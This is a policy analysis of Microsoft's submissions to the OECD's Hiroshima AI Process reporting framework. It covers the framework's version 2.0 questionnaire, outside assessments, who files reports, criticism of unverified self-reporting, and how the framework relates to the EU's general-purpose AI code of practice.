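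One case of misuse is publicly documented. Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services could do and resold the access. A court in Virginia unsealed the complaint in January 2025, and in February Microsoft named four of the developers behind the group's tools.

Most of the figures in the report measure effort. Microsoft had more than 540 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time, and 99 per cent of employees had completed an ethics course that covers the subject. It had published 40 guides to its AI platform services since 2019. The report gives no safety test results for a named model, but it links to technical reports on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4 model families and to a paper on Phi-3's safety training. One of the few test scores in the text is for PromptWizard, a tool for writing better prompts,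 whose accuracy fell from 87 to 81.9 per cent when it had fewer examples to learn from.

The OECD report contains less about failures than Microsoft's May 2024 transparency report, in which the company disclosed how often NewsGuard's testers had got problematic images out of Microsoft Designer. It does include a newer piece of outside assurance. In early 2025 an independent body certified that Microsoft 365 Copilot met ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how Microsoft manages the product's risks and does not measure how often the product goes wrong.

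Parts of the report appear to have been written for another purpose. In an answer about research, Microsoft refers readers to a "Measurement section earlier in this report", but the OECD's form has no such section. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), which it planned to publish the following month, has a section called "Measure". It also contains the same 77 per cent figure for sensitive uses, as DIGIT reported. Microsoft probably drew on one draft for both documents, so much of what it told the OECD would have become public a few weeks later anyway.

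## Later reporting and outside assessment

### How others read the first reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks*, published in September 2025, analysed 20 reports, including the one Microsoft submitted in April 2025. OECD staff compared the answers by theme and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including attacking their own systems and using AI tools that help explain how a model behaves. A later OECD page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, puts the number of reports at 25, five of which arrived after the analysis was published.

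The OECD (2025) announced in a press release that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". This goes further than the evidence, which came from the companies' own reports and shows only that they say they are taking such steps.

A broader assessment followed in January 2026 from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports then available, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed people who had helped design the framework or worked for large AI companies. Unlike earlier researchers, they sought out organisations that had chosen not to report and people who knew little about the process.

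They found the reports hard to compare. Lengths ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as AI developers and six mainly as organisations that use it. For example, when the OECD asked how they classify risks, Microsoft replied with several paragraphs and three definitions of dangerous capabilities, while Anthropic, which filed on the same day, referred readers to a section of its website.

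### Version 2.0 of the questionnaire

The OECD launched a new version of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, after testing the changes with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the main aim was to make reporting easier, especially for small and medium-sized companies. The new version keeps the seven sections and their links to the code's 11 actions.

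Respondents to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now begin by stating whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI systems. This should clear up some of the confusion that Bogen and colleagues found, but it helps less with Microsoft, which does all three. Microsoft can select every role and still give a single answer for all of them, so a reader may not be able to tell whether a safeguard covers a model Microsoft trained or one it resells.

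Many questions now combine tick boxes with written explanations. Three OECD staff members, Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo, wrote in the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* that this lets readers see how many organisations report a practice as well as how they carry it out. But a tick doesn't show how much effort a company made. A company may tick "independent third-party red teaming" whether it hired two consultants for an afternoon or gave a university team three months with the model.

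Some of the new questions are more searching than the old ones. The OECD now asks each company how it sets the threshold at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", a word the G7 code doesn't define. A company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead. The OECD also asks who can approve a release and what evidence they need. These questions make up for some of what it cut after the 2024 pilot, but it still doesn't ask for test scores. Most questions have a space for the tools and metrics a company uses, which the company can fill in without giving any results.

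The OECD's copyright question has an odd list of "safeguards" that a company can tick. Several fit the word, such as keeping pirate websites out of the training data. Others, such as preparing data through a "transformative" process or training AI in a way that is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, read more like a legal defence. Both phrases come from American arguments that copying a work for certain purposes is lawful without the owner's permission. A company that ticks these options tells the OECD why it thinks it may train on other people's work, which does not protect the people who made it. Microsoft had already taken a similar legal position in its 2025 report.

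The OECD also added questions about AI agents, systems that can use tools and take actions with some independence. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, by Russo and Choi, published on 1 December 2026, found that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported over the summer build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.

Only eight organisations described examining everything connected to the model as well as the model itself. This matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do real damage once it has access to a company's email and payment system. One very small company wrote that it checks what each tool "could do without human action". A reliable count was not possible from the first reports because the OECD had not asked every organisation the same direct questions about agents.

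### Microsoft's second report

Microsoft has now reported twice. As of 30 November 2026, the OECD's list of submissions includes a Microsoft report for the third quarter of 2026, with a publication date of 2 October. The OECD encourages annual updates, but Microsoft's two publication dates are nearly 18 months apart. Microsoft had a reasonable excuse for part of the gap, because the OECD announced in March 2026 that a new questionnaire was coming, opened it at the end of May, and gave all 31 of the summer's reports the same publication date.

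Microsoft also helped shape the new questions, as it had the old ones. In its *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published on 1 September 2026, the company wrote that it had contributed to the "OECD-led informal task force" behind version 2.0. It approved of the new version, saying that it "streamlines reporting" and covers new topics such as agents. Microsoft listed this work under regulation, as an example of sharing information to reassure regulators, customers and users. The main text of its 2024 report did not mention the Hiroshima process.

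The 2026 transparency report updates several figures from Microsoft's first report to the OECD. Microsoft carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, over 30 per cent of them concerning agents, compared with 396 cases in 2024. It reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and its AI Red Team completed more than 100 operations in 2025. The programme is growing along with the company's AI business, but the rise in reviews could mean that Microsoft is being more careful or just that it is launching more products that need review.

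Microsoft also rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the basis for much of its first report. The new version has separate requirements for models, for platforms on which customers build, and for finished applications. It is also the first version to include a chapter on Microsoft's use of other companies' AI. If Microsoft's answers to the OECD followed the same divisions, they would be much easier to check against a code meant for developers.

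### Who reports and who does not

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first year had filed a second report, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD does not state in its list why the other nine had not, and some of them had filed their first report only in late 2025.

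The growth has come partly from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026. The newcomers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Cohere, a Canadian developer of large models, also joined. The framework is reaching more kinds of organisation, as the OECD intended, but the larger total is little indication of whether the companies with the most powerful models are taking part. Meta has never filed a report, although it sat on the task force that informed the first questionnaire.

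When the OECD launched version 2.0, it listed more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete it, including Microsoft. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a new report on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and the French model developer Mistral AI were among those that did not. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September, but it will use any that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

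### The case against self-reporting, and the replies

The main objection to the framework is that companies write the answers and nobody checks them. In the disclaimer beside its list, the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. It recognises participants under a "HAIP Brand", but warns that the brand is not an endorsement of their practices and that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. In 2025, Microsoft wrote that no AI malfunction had caused an incident the year before, and the OECD published the statement without verifying it.

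Bogen and colleagues, who broadly support the framework, think public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure that companies manage risks thoroughly. They want stronger verification and more clarity about whom the reports are for. Both would be hard to get from a voluntary scheme, since a company that dislikes the scrutiny can stop reporting. University of Tokyo researchers already met objections when they interviewed 11 of the first participants and suggested scoring or ranking the reports.

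Defenders of self-reporting can answer that an unverified public statement still has value, because competitors, journalists and former employees can read it and may know if it is wrong. Bogen and colleagues expect business customers to use the reports to compare suppliers, and researchers to use them to identify good practice. They also see a benefit inside companies, because a firm's departments must agree on how it manages risk before it can describe this in one document.

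This defence works better for Microsoft's answer about dangerous capabilities, which outsiders could compare with a published policy, than for its claim about incidents. The OECD improved matters slightly in version 2.0 by asking companies for links to published test results and other documents, but the links help only if those documents are informative.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa see contracts as one way for soft law to have an effect. A contract could give a supplier's answers to the OECD more force. For example, a hospital buying an AI assistant could require the supplier to guarantee that its answers are true, and could sue if one was false. But the hospital would have to check the answers itself, and few hospitals have the staff to investigate how Microsoft tests its models.

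Companies make the more practical argument that a common format saves them work. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce presented the framework as a way to reduce fragmentation in AI governance. Microsoft similarly told the OECD in 2025 that the frameworks it deals with have "significant overlap in core expectations". If governments accept one report where they might have asked for seven, a company can spend the time it saves on testing. The drawback is that a company can also meet a request with material it wrote for another purpose, as Microsoft probably did in 2025.

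### The EU's code of practice

The argument about duplication matters most in Europe, where AI companies face binding rules. Microsoft signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Both that code and the G7 code are voluntary, and a company that drops the G7 code risks only embarrassment. But companies can use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding, and a company that left the code would still have to satisfy the act another way. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

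The G7 code went beyond Microsoft's earlier promises mainly on training data. Microsoft told the OECD little about its data sources in 2025. It has since published a data summary and a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits, for its image generator MAI-Image-1. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft said it made this change, which the G7 had encouraged, to meet transparency obligations under EU law. It also said it was proud to be among the first to release a model under the EU code.

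Something similar seems to have happened to Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company revised in early 2026, partly to "align with emerging regulatory requirements". The revision clarified how Microsoft tracks two further dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The EU code names both among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, so it was probably one influence on the revision. Microsoft said the changes did not reflect shifts in operational policy. By that account, the law made Microsoft explain more but may not have changed its practices.

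Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter wrote about the overlap between the two codes in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. Their organisation, the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, had compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the EU code in June 2026. It found that 80 per cent of the OECD's questions touch on matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58 per cent of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly with the rules. A company that has prepared its evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it for the OECD, but it can't send the same file.

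Ségerie and Salter also stress that reports to the OECD are public, while much of the paperwork under the EU rules is not. Critics of the G7 reports tend to overlook that regulators in Brussels can compare them with the confidential evidence they can demand from the same company. If Microsoft described a safeguard to the OECD that its own files contradicted, the Commission could notice.
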